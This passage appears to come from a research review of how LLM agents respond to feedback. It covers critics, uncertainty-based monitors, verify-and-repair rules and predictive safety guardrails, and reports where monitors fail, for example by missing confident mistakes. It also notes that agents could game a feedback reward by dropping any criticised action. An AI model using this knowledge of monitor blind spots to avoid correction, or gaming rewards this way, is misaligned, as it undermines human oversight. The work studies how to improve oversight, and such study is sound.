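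The models kept more flexibility when they answered in their own words. When prompted to take the opposing side, Llama gave answers that scored 6.28 for agreement with that side before training and 5.12 afterwards, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. It could still argue for a position that it almost never selected in multiple-choice questions. In models trained by reinforcement learning, steerability in free text fell as training went on, but a larger β did not make it fall further. The link between stronger training and lost steerability is therefore clearer for multiple-choice answers than for free text.

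#### Restoring steerability

When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognise which option matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues therefore gave the trained Llama models extra training on recognition alone. The models had to identify the matching option for each side but did not have to adopt that side as their own answer. The table shows averages over twelve versions of the model, one for each side of six value disagreements:

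| Stage | Prefers the trained side by default | Recognises both sides | Follows both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Recognition training restored steerability, even though the models still usually preferred the side they had first learned to favour. This is good evidence that a strong default preference need not stop a model from changing its choice. It is weaker evidence about entropy, because the default measure counts which option is more likely and not by how much. The recognition questions also closely resembled the steering instructions, which may have helped the models, but steerability also recovered in free-text answers, which looked quite different.

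Dierking and colleagues and Sorensen and colleagues gave their models instructions or examples before the models answered, so neither study tested whether a model would correct an earlier action. Dierking and colleagues' experiment comes closer because a guardrail, like a correction, may tell an agent to do something other than its default. A model that can't follow such an instruction at the start will probably also struggle to follow it after making a mistake, but a model that follows it at the start may still fail to do so once its own action is in the context.

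### Agents that stop learning from answers

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to rely less on the information it receives. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must ask questions to solve a task. In MediQ, for example, an agent questions a simulated patient and updates its confidence in several possible answers to a medical question. As training continued, the agents' rewards rose, but their questions became no more informative and they improved little at using the replies.

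To find out how much an agent depended on the patient, Zou and colleagues replaced each of the patient's replies with "Unknown". Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50, a loss of 10.75 points. After training, it lowered the score from 61.00 to 55.50, a loss of 5.5 points. A measure of how consistently the agent kept its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

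The trained agent may have become better at diagnosing from the initial description, and if so, keeping its judgement would often be sensible. But its weak use of the patient's answers is also consistent with the results in ALFWorld, where belief inertia persisted after reinforcement learning.

Zou and colleagues call the problem information self-locking, because two weaknesses prevent each other from improving. An agent that ignores answers gets no more reward for a good question than for a bad one, so training does not favour good questions. If it asks only poor questions, it gets few useful answers to learn from. Their experiments support the first part of this explanation. When they kept an agent's questions fixed but interpreted the answers with a better method, informative questions became more closely linked to high rewards.

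The proposed remedy, AREW, gives an agent separate credit for asking questions and for using the replies. It marks a question as good if the reply contains new information, and an update as good if the agent's confidence in the truth rises. These marks adjust the credit that each step receives from the final reward. When inferring a user's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.3% with AREW and 18.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On difficult troubleshooting problems, the corresponding scores were 42.3% and 21.3%.

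Agents trained with AREW also scored better on measures of belief updating, so they used feedback better at test time. However, training had directly rewarded similar updates, and the feedback consisted of answers to the agent's questions, not objections to its actions.

The size of the gains is uncertain. To test how errors in the marks affect AREW, Zou and colleagues reversed some marks at random. In the preference task, the score was 40.0% with a tenth of the marks reversed but 65.0% with a fifth reversed. With half reversed, when the marks carry no information, the score was 30.3%, still above ordinary training. These irregular results suggest that scores vary a good deal between training runs.

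### Learning to match a distribution

Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to preserve in-context steerability. Each training sequence begins with a task description, followed by many examples in random order, such as one person's survey answers or numbers drawn from one distribution. The model learns to predict each example from the description and the examples before it.

Many outputs are possible at the first example, so training rewards the model for spreading its probability over all of them, and then for updating that distribution at later examples based on what it has seen.

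In 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, models with Spectrum Tuning gave the actual answers higher probabilities than their pretrained versions did. Accuracy improved in 3 comparisons, fell in 2 and stayed about the same in 10. So the method mostly improved the probabilities without changing which answer the models rated most likely.

Spectrum Tuning normally starts from a pretrained model, so it avoids much of the damage from instruction tuning rather than repairing it. But it also worked on instruction-tuned models, reducing their average loss on the multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum Tuning models. This shows that further training can undo much of the excess concentration.

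The method improves how models respond to descriptions and examples given during use. No one has tested whether it also makes them better at handling criticism. The resulting models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of knowledge and skill.

### Learning what actions do

Developers often train agents to imitate expert runs before reinforcement learning begins. The model receives the expert's actions and the environment's responses but learns to predict only the actions. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the responses too, a method they call ActObs. It requires no extra data because the recorded runs already contain the responses.

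They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 runs in a computer terminal, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the agents solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Model | What it first learned to predict | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | actions only | 5.6 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
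| Qwen3-4B | actions and responses | 7.2 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | actions only | 12.3 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | actions and responses | 11.0 | 19.3 | 27.0 |

For the larger model, ActObs made a single attempt slightly less reliable but increased the number of tasks solved within 16 attempts from 21 to 24. The standard errors for 16 attempts were 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the smaller model's gain with 16 attempts could be due to chance.

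The agents trained with ActObs kept more entropy after reinforcement learning. They were about as certain as the other agents of the first few tokens of a command, but less certain of later ones, which often specify options, arguments and file paths. This uncertainty is useful because an agent repairing a failed call may need to keep the tool and change an argument. One agent solved a task by changing the launch settings of a virtual machine one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked.

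Extra randomness did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter agent trained on actions alone until its entropy matched that of the ActObs agent. The actions-only agent's scores changed by at most 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks.

ActObs also kept the models good at predicting what the terminal would return, whereas models trained only on actions became worse at this than before training. An agent that predicts output well might notice more readily that a call has failed, but Zhang and colleagues measured only task success and the prediction of terminal output, not whether the agents changed a failed action more often.

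### Learning from corrected runs

Two recent methods add corrections to the runs an agent learns from, but remove the corrections before training. The agent therefore learns to avoid mistakes but not to respond when someone points one out.

#### Rewinding bad steps

*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a critic to score each step from 0 to 10 during training, usually after the critic had seen the step's result. If the score was 3 or lower, the program rewound the environment, a model rewrote the action using the critic's comments, and the run continued from the rewritten action. Half of the training runs used this procedure, and the agent produced the other half without help.

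After training, the agent works without a critic. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings. DAPO is a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO.

| Training | Critic during the test? | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 47.1% |
| DAPO | no | 53.2% |
| ProCeedRL | no | 55.2% |
| Imitation of successful corrected runs | no | 59.0% |
| None | yes, the model itself | 69.2% |

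Training on corrected runs clearly helped, and imitating the successful ones worked better than reinforcement learning. But an untrained agent did better still when it could criticise and redo its own steps during the test. Training thus gave only about half the benefit of an active critic, though each run with the critic required about 2.5 times as much generated text.

With the active critic, the model can use feedback when the harness removes the bad step and asks for a replacement, but this result doesn't show what the agent would do if the failed action remained in its context. ProCeedRL improves task success without a critic, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether it makes the agent more responsive to one.

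Rewriting can make a good action worse, so correcting more steps does not always help. In a version of the method for web-search tasks, doubling the number of rewritten steps reduced accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, from 29.5% to 19.1%.

#### Correcting runs that always fail

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when every attempt in a group fails, which is when GRPO would learn nothing. In one example, a phone company's customer-service agent has to ask the customer to use a tool on the customer's own device, but it mistakes the tool for one of its own and repeatedly tries to call it. In this domain, Qwen3-8B solved 36.8% of tasks at the first attempt both before and after ordinary GRPO training.

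The method, called RTI, repairs such runs in three stages. A validator that can see the grading criteria looks for a mistake that would ruin the run. A corrector rewrites that step in the agent's own style. A verifier then rejects the new step if it reveals information the agent could not have had. By default, the same model plays all three roles.

RTI also discards corrected steps that the agent would have been very unlikely to write, because they can make training unstable. It can still keep a correction that reverses a confident choice, as long as the agent could plausibly have written the rest of the step. This is because the filter averages over all the tokens in a step. In a 100-token step, one deciding token with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.07 nats to the average.

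RTI outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning across five benchmarks. These results measure task success, and the trained agent never sees the validator's objection. If the phone company's agent learns to ask the customer from the start, it won't need correction there, but it may still repeat a new kind of mistake after being corrected.

Developers could train an agent's response to criticism by leaving the mistaken action and the criticism in the context and rewarding the agent for what it does next. They would also have to include criticism of correct actions, because otherwise the agent could earn the full reward by abandoning any action that someone criticised.

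## When should an agent keep its original action?

An agent should keep its original action when changing it is more likely to make a successful run fail than to make a failing run succeed. This depends on how often the agent fails without help, how well it copes with interruptions, and how accurate the feedback is. In one experiment, a critic that predicted failure well on recorded runs cut an agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

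Entropy is somewhat useful for finding runs that need correction, but much less useful for finding the right step. A monitor that triggers only on high entropy will miss confident mistakes.

### When intervention pays

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a critic. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent fails on its own. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and the disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. The critic therefore adds p·r to the success rate and takes away (1 − p)·d:

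change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides and dividing by r + d gives the condition

p > d/(r + d).

Suppose a critic rescues 30% of the runs that would otherwise fail and spoils 10% of those that would otherwise succeed. The critic then helps only if the agent would fail more than 25% of its tasks on its own, so an agent that fails 20% does worse with the critic than without it.

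In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. At those rates, intervention helps if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so intervention should have helped. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent would fail about 893 on its own, and the critic would turn about 107 of those failures into successes. It would also cause the agent to fail about 60 of the 107 tasks it would have completed on its own. The net gain would be 47 tasks, or 4.7 points, which matches the gain in the pilot.

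The condition only says that recoveries must outnumber disruptions, so that agreement is not evidence for it. The real test is whether rates from a pilot hold for other tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time, and the pilot's rates would imply a gain of about 8 points. The actual gains were 1.1 to 2.8 points, so the pilot predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size. Its disruption rate was bound to be rough, because an agent that solves 10.7% of 50 tasks has only about five successes to disrupt in each run.

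### A critic that made agents worse

The critic was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on about 7,600 steps from runs on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk of failure than a step from a successful run 94% of the time.

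The critic intervened when it put the risk above 60%, up to three times per run. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that gave no reasons. Vasudev and colleagues tested both methods with raw and with calibrated risk estimates, which makes four versions. The table shows success rates in percent, with the range over the four versions:

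| Agent's model | HotPotQA, no critic | HotPotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.0 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost 26 points even with its best version, while GLM lost none with its best version. On GAIA, every version lowered all three agents' success. The largest significant gain on ALFWorld was Qwen's 2.8 points.

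Every run that the critic spoiled would otherwise have succeeded within the agent's first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted. Qwen then started searching, the critic interrupted again, and the run ended without an answer. This affected MiniMax most. The share of its HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, so its collapse came largely from running out of steps.

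Delaying the critic's intervention does not always help. When the critic could undo Qwen's actions only after step 5, the agent scored 53% on HotPotQA, still below the 57% it reached alone. On ALFWorld, late intervention eliminated the gain.

The critic was also worse at choosing when to intervene than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen failed only 42 on its own, so at least 36 of the tasks it repeatedly interrupted were ones Qwen could solve alone. Intervening equally often at random steps gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% with the critic. AUROC measures how well a critic ranks steps, so a critic can score well and still raise too many alarms. A good score on recorded runs therefore doesn't make a critic safe to use, but this experiment doesn't show that accurate warnings do harm.

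Adding an explanation did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote a short comment to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### What a perfect critic could add

If a critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotPotQA and compared it with another use of computing power, which is to let the agent finish two runs and pick the better one:

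| Agent's model | One run | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Choosing between two runs after they finish can achieve a higher success rate than intervening during a run, because it never disrupts a good run. But it requires a second run and a judge that can tell which run succeeded. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

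The two-run figures also suggest that some of the measured disruption is random variation between runs. If both were ordinary runs without a critic, Qwen's second run must have solved about 11 tasks in 100 that its first run failed, and failed about 11 that its first run solved. In the set of 100 tasks above, adding the critic changed 7 runs from failure to success and 11 from success to failure, which is not far from what rerunning the agent without it would do. MiniMax's loss is much too large for random variation to explain.

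The published counts of recoveries and disruptions also conflict with the success rates. For Qwen on HotPotQA and GAIA together, Vasudev and colleagues list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would mean an improvement, but the success rates fell. The success rates are safer evidence than the estimated values of r and d.

### Which runs to correct, and at which step

A critic would do less damage if it knew which runs needed help and where to give it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this by intervening at every step. They took 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. For each step except the last, they replayed the run up to that point, added a message to the context and let the agent finish. They repeated this with four kinds of help:

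- a reflection on the state of the task, from the agent's own model
- a critique and a corrected next action, from a critic that could check a copy of the environment
- a next action from a stronger model, which the agent had to carry out
- guidance from an adviser with notes on the agent's typical failures

This produced about 82,000 continuations. They include steps where no ordinary monitor would have acted, so they show what such monitors miss as well as what they achieve.

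A classifier that combined 14 uncertainty measures, including token entropy and token probabilities, identified failing runs on AppWorld moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Leaving successful runs alone matters because all four kinds of help lowered their average score when given at a random step, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

No single measure was much use for finding the step where guidance would help most. Within each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and compared this with how much the adviser's guidance improved the outcome at each step. The best measure, P(True), had a median rank correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own step is correct. It was among the worst measures for detecting Gemma's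 failing runs, so a measure that works better for one of these tasks may work poorly for the other.

Finding the agent's first mistake did not show when to help. In runs that could be rescued, the first error a judge identified was usually in the last third of the run, while help worked best in the middle. The best step also depended on the kind of help. Within a run, the rankings of steps for different kinds of help had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19.

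#### A monitor that learns the value of help

Li and colleagues trained a monitor called VoS (Value of Steering) on the measured outcomes. It uses the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number to predict how much the adviser's guidance would change the final score, and it intervenes only if the prediction passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Li and colleagues capped the share of successful training runs that VoS could disturb at 5% to 30%. VoS can intervene during a run or rewind a finished run to the most promising step.

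VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, by an average of 7.8 points, and outperformed the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of them. The gains varied widely. Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 52.5% to 71.1% when VoS intervened during runs and to 78.4% when it intervened afterwards. The other ten gains averaged 4.9 points. On AppWorld, Qwen gained only about 1 point, but intervening once in every run would have lowered its performance by 9.9 points.

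Part of the gain came from trying again, which Li and colleagues measured by rewinding runs to the same steps without adding a message. For Gemma on ALFWorld, the gain from finished runs was 10.7 points, or 5.0 after subtracting the effect of rewinding. VoS still had the best result of all the triggers in 10 of the 12 combinations.

VoS shows that uncertainty can guide intervention when a monitor learns from the actual effects of intervening. Collecting data on those effects takes substantial resources, and a developer would have to do it again for a new agent or kind of task.

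### What a high-entropy trigger misses

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler monitor, which triggers help for web-search agents when entropy is high. The monitor compares the average token entropy of each step with two thresholds. It never intervenes below the lower threshold, and between the two, the chance of intervention rises with entropy. Above the upper threshold, the agent gets guidance from a larger model unless it received some at the previous step.

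To set the thresholds, Zhang and colleagues had a model compare failed runs with successful ones and label the wrong steps. With Qwen3-8B, a wrong intermediate step had higher entropy than a right one 62% of the time, compared with 72% for final answers and 50% expected by chance.

They also reported the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.20 for right and wrong intermediate steps, so at any threshold, the share of wrong steps above it can exceed the share of right steps above it by at most 20 percentage points. A trigger that left 80% of the right steps alone would therefore miss at least 60% of the wrong ones. For final answers, where the statistic was 0.38, it would miss at least 42%.

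A monitor that flags high-entropy steps misses low-entropy errors. If confident agents are also harder to correct, the monitor helps least where agents are most likely to persist in a mistake. Asking agents how confident they are is no substitute, since Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps in Li and colleagues' tests. The monitor can't simply flag low-entropy steps instead, because most confident steps are right. Catching confident mistakes requires checks that don't depend on uncertainty, such as testing an action's result or reviewing every irreversible action.

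ExpSeek did help its agents. Over four web benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 41.5%. But the timing of the guidance contributed little to accuracy, as a comparison with guidance at every opportunity shows:

| Guidance | GAIA accuracy | xbench accuracy | Time per GAIA question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 25.6% | 67 seconds |
| When entropy is high | 36.9% | 37.2% | 128 seconds |
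| At every opportunity | 38.8% | 36.4% | 330 seconds |

The entropy trigger mainly saved time. Frequent intervention did no harm in ExpSeek, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' critic lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GAIA. The two agents used different tools, which may explain part of the difference, but the content of the feedback probably matters too. ExpSeek's guidance suggested what to do next, while the critic either undid the action or warned that it might fail.

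### When the verifier and the repair are unreliable

An agent that receives an objection usually has to decide about one plan, not about a whole set of tasks. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive the same condition for this case. A verifier votes several times on whether the plan is valid, and a repairer can rewrite it. Let b be the probability that the plan is valid, given the votes. Let α be the probability that a repair fixes an invalid plan and β the probability that it breaks a valid one. The expected gain from one more repair is

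(1 − b)α − bβ,

so the agent should keep its plan once b reaches α/(α + β). This is the earlier condition, with 1 − b in place of p, α in place of r and β in place of d.

Bayes' rule gives b, the probability that the original action is right, from the votes, the verifier's error rates and how often original actions are right. In one test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 70% of Qwen2.5-3B's first solutions were right. The verifier accepted 82% of valid solutions and 36% of invalid ones. If five of the verifier's eight votes favour a first solution, b is 0.75, but if only four do, b is 0.27.

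Whether to keep the solution then depends on the repairer. In this test, the repairer fixed 32% of invalid solutions and broke 79% of valid ones, so the agent should keep any solution with b above 0.29. It should therefore keep a solution with five votes and repair one with four. In a more favourable setting, the repairer fixed 42% and broke only 2%, which raises the threshold to 0.95, so the agent should send both solutions for repair.

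The destructive repairer was artificial. Wu and colleagues had altered its copy of each problem, for instance by changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", while the verifier saw the original. The table gives the percentage of valid final solutions in the two settings:

| Rule | Normal repairer | Misled repairer |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Always repair five times | 87.5 | 11.6 |
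| VRR-Stop: repair only if the expected gain is positive | 84.5 | 72.2 |
| VRR-Guard: replace a solution only if the new one has at least five more votes | 81.0 | 74.2 |

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than five forced repairs. With the misled repairer, however, it scored only 2.2 points higher than never repairing, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule is valuable because it gave good results in both settings, and it may not be clear in advance which setting applies.

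VRR-Stop needs a reasonable estimate of the verifier's reliability. When Llama-3-8B was the verifier, it accepted 39% of valid solutions and 36% of invalid ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. The estimation method, which doesn't use the correct answers, put the verifier's rejection rate for valid solutions at 8%, but the true rate was 61%. VRR-Stop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence and sent many valid solutions to the repairer with misleading feedback. Only 22.3% of the final solutions were valid, compared with 80.3% without repair.

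VRR-Guard, which does not use these estimates, kept 79.3% valid in the same test. Requiring a large margin before giving up the original action is therefore a good fallback when the feedback's reliability is unknown, although it misses improvements, as it did with the normal repairer.

### Forecasts of harm

A guardrail may also have to judge consequences that have not happened yet. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tests guardrails that use a model to forecast what an action will lead to. The agents worked without forecasts, with forecasts they could request, or with a gate that checked each action and sent risky ones back for revision. The table shows scores out of 100 for HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about access and privacy:

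| Agent's model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

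The gate made all four agents here safer, but three of them completed less of their work, and the gate used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, it increased confirmed safe successes for Gemini from 20% to 33% and reduced them for the other three. The forecasts were a weak point, since several models missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the current action.

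In the digital workflows, agents requested an optional forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. Stubbornness was not the main problem, since their next action differed from the one they had proposed in 88% to 95% of cases, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was at most 20%. Like the models that gave too much weight to contradictory advice, these agents could respond to feedback without benefiting from it, so counting changed actions would make them look much easier to correct than they were.

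Wrong feedback can also cause an agent to keep its original action. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast put the risk at zero, so the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. An agent more responsive to feedback would have made the same mistake.

The researchers altered what Qwen received from the gate to test whether the content of the forecasts mattered. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text while keeping the verdicts raised safety from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Reversing both the verdicts and the advice raised safety to 90.1 but lowered completion to 13.7. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that the agent understood its feedback, because an agent that can hardly act breaks few rules.

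The researchers also replaced the forecasts with the results of trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. This more reliable feedback did not help Qwen, whose safety score was 84.7 and completion score 78.3. But Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7.
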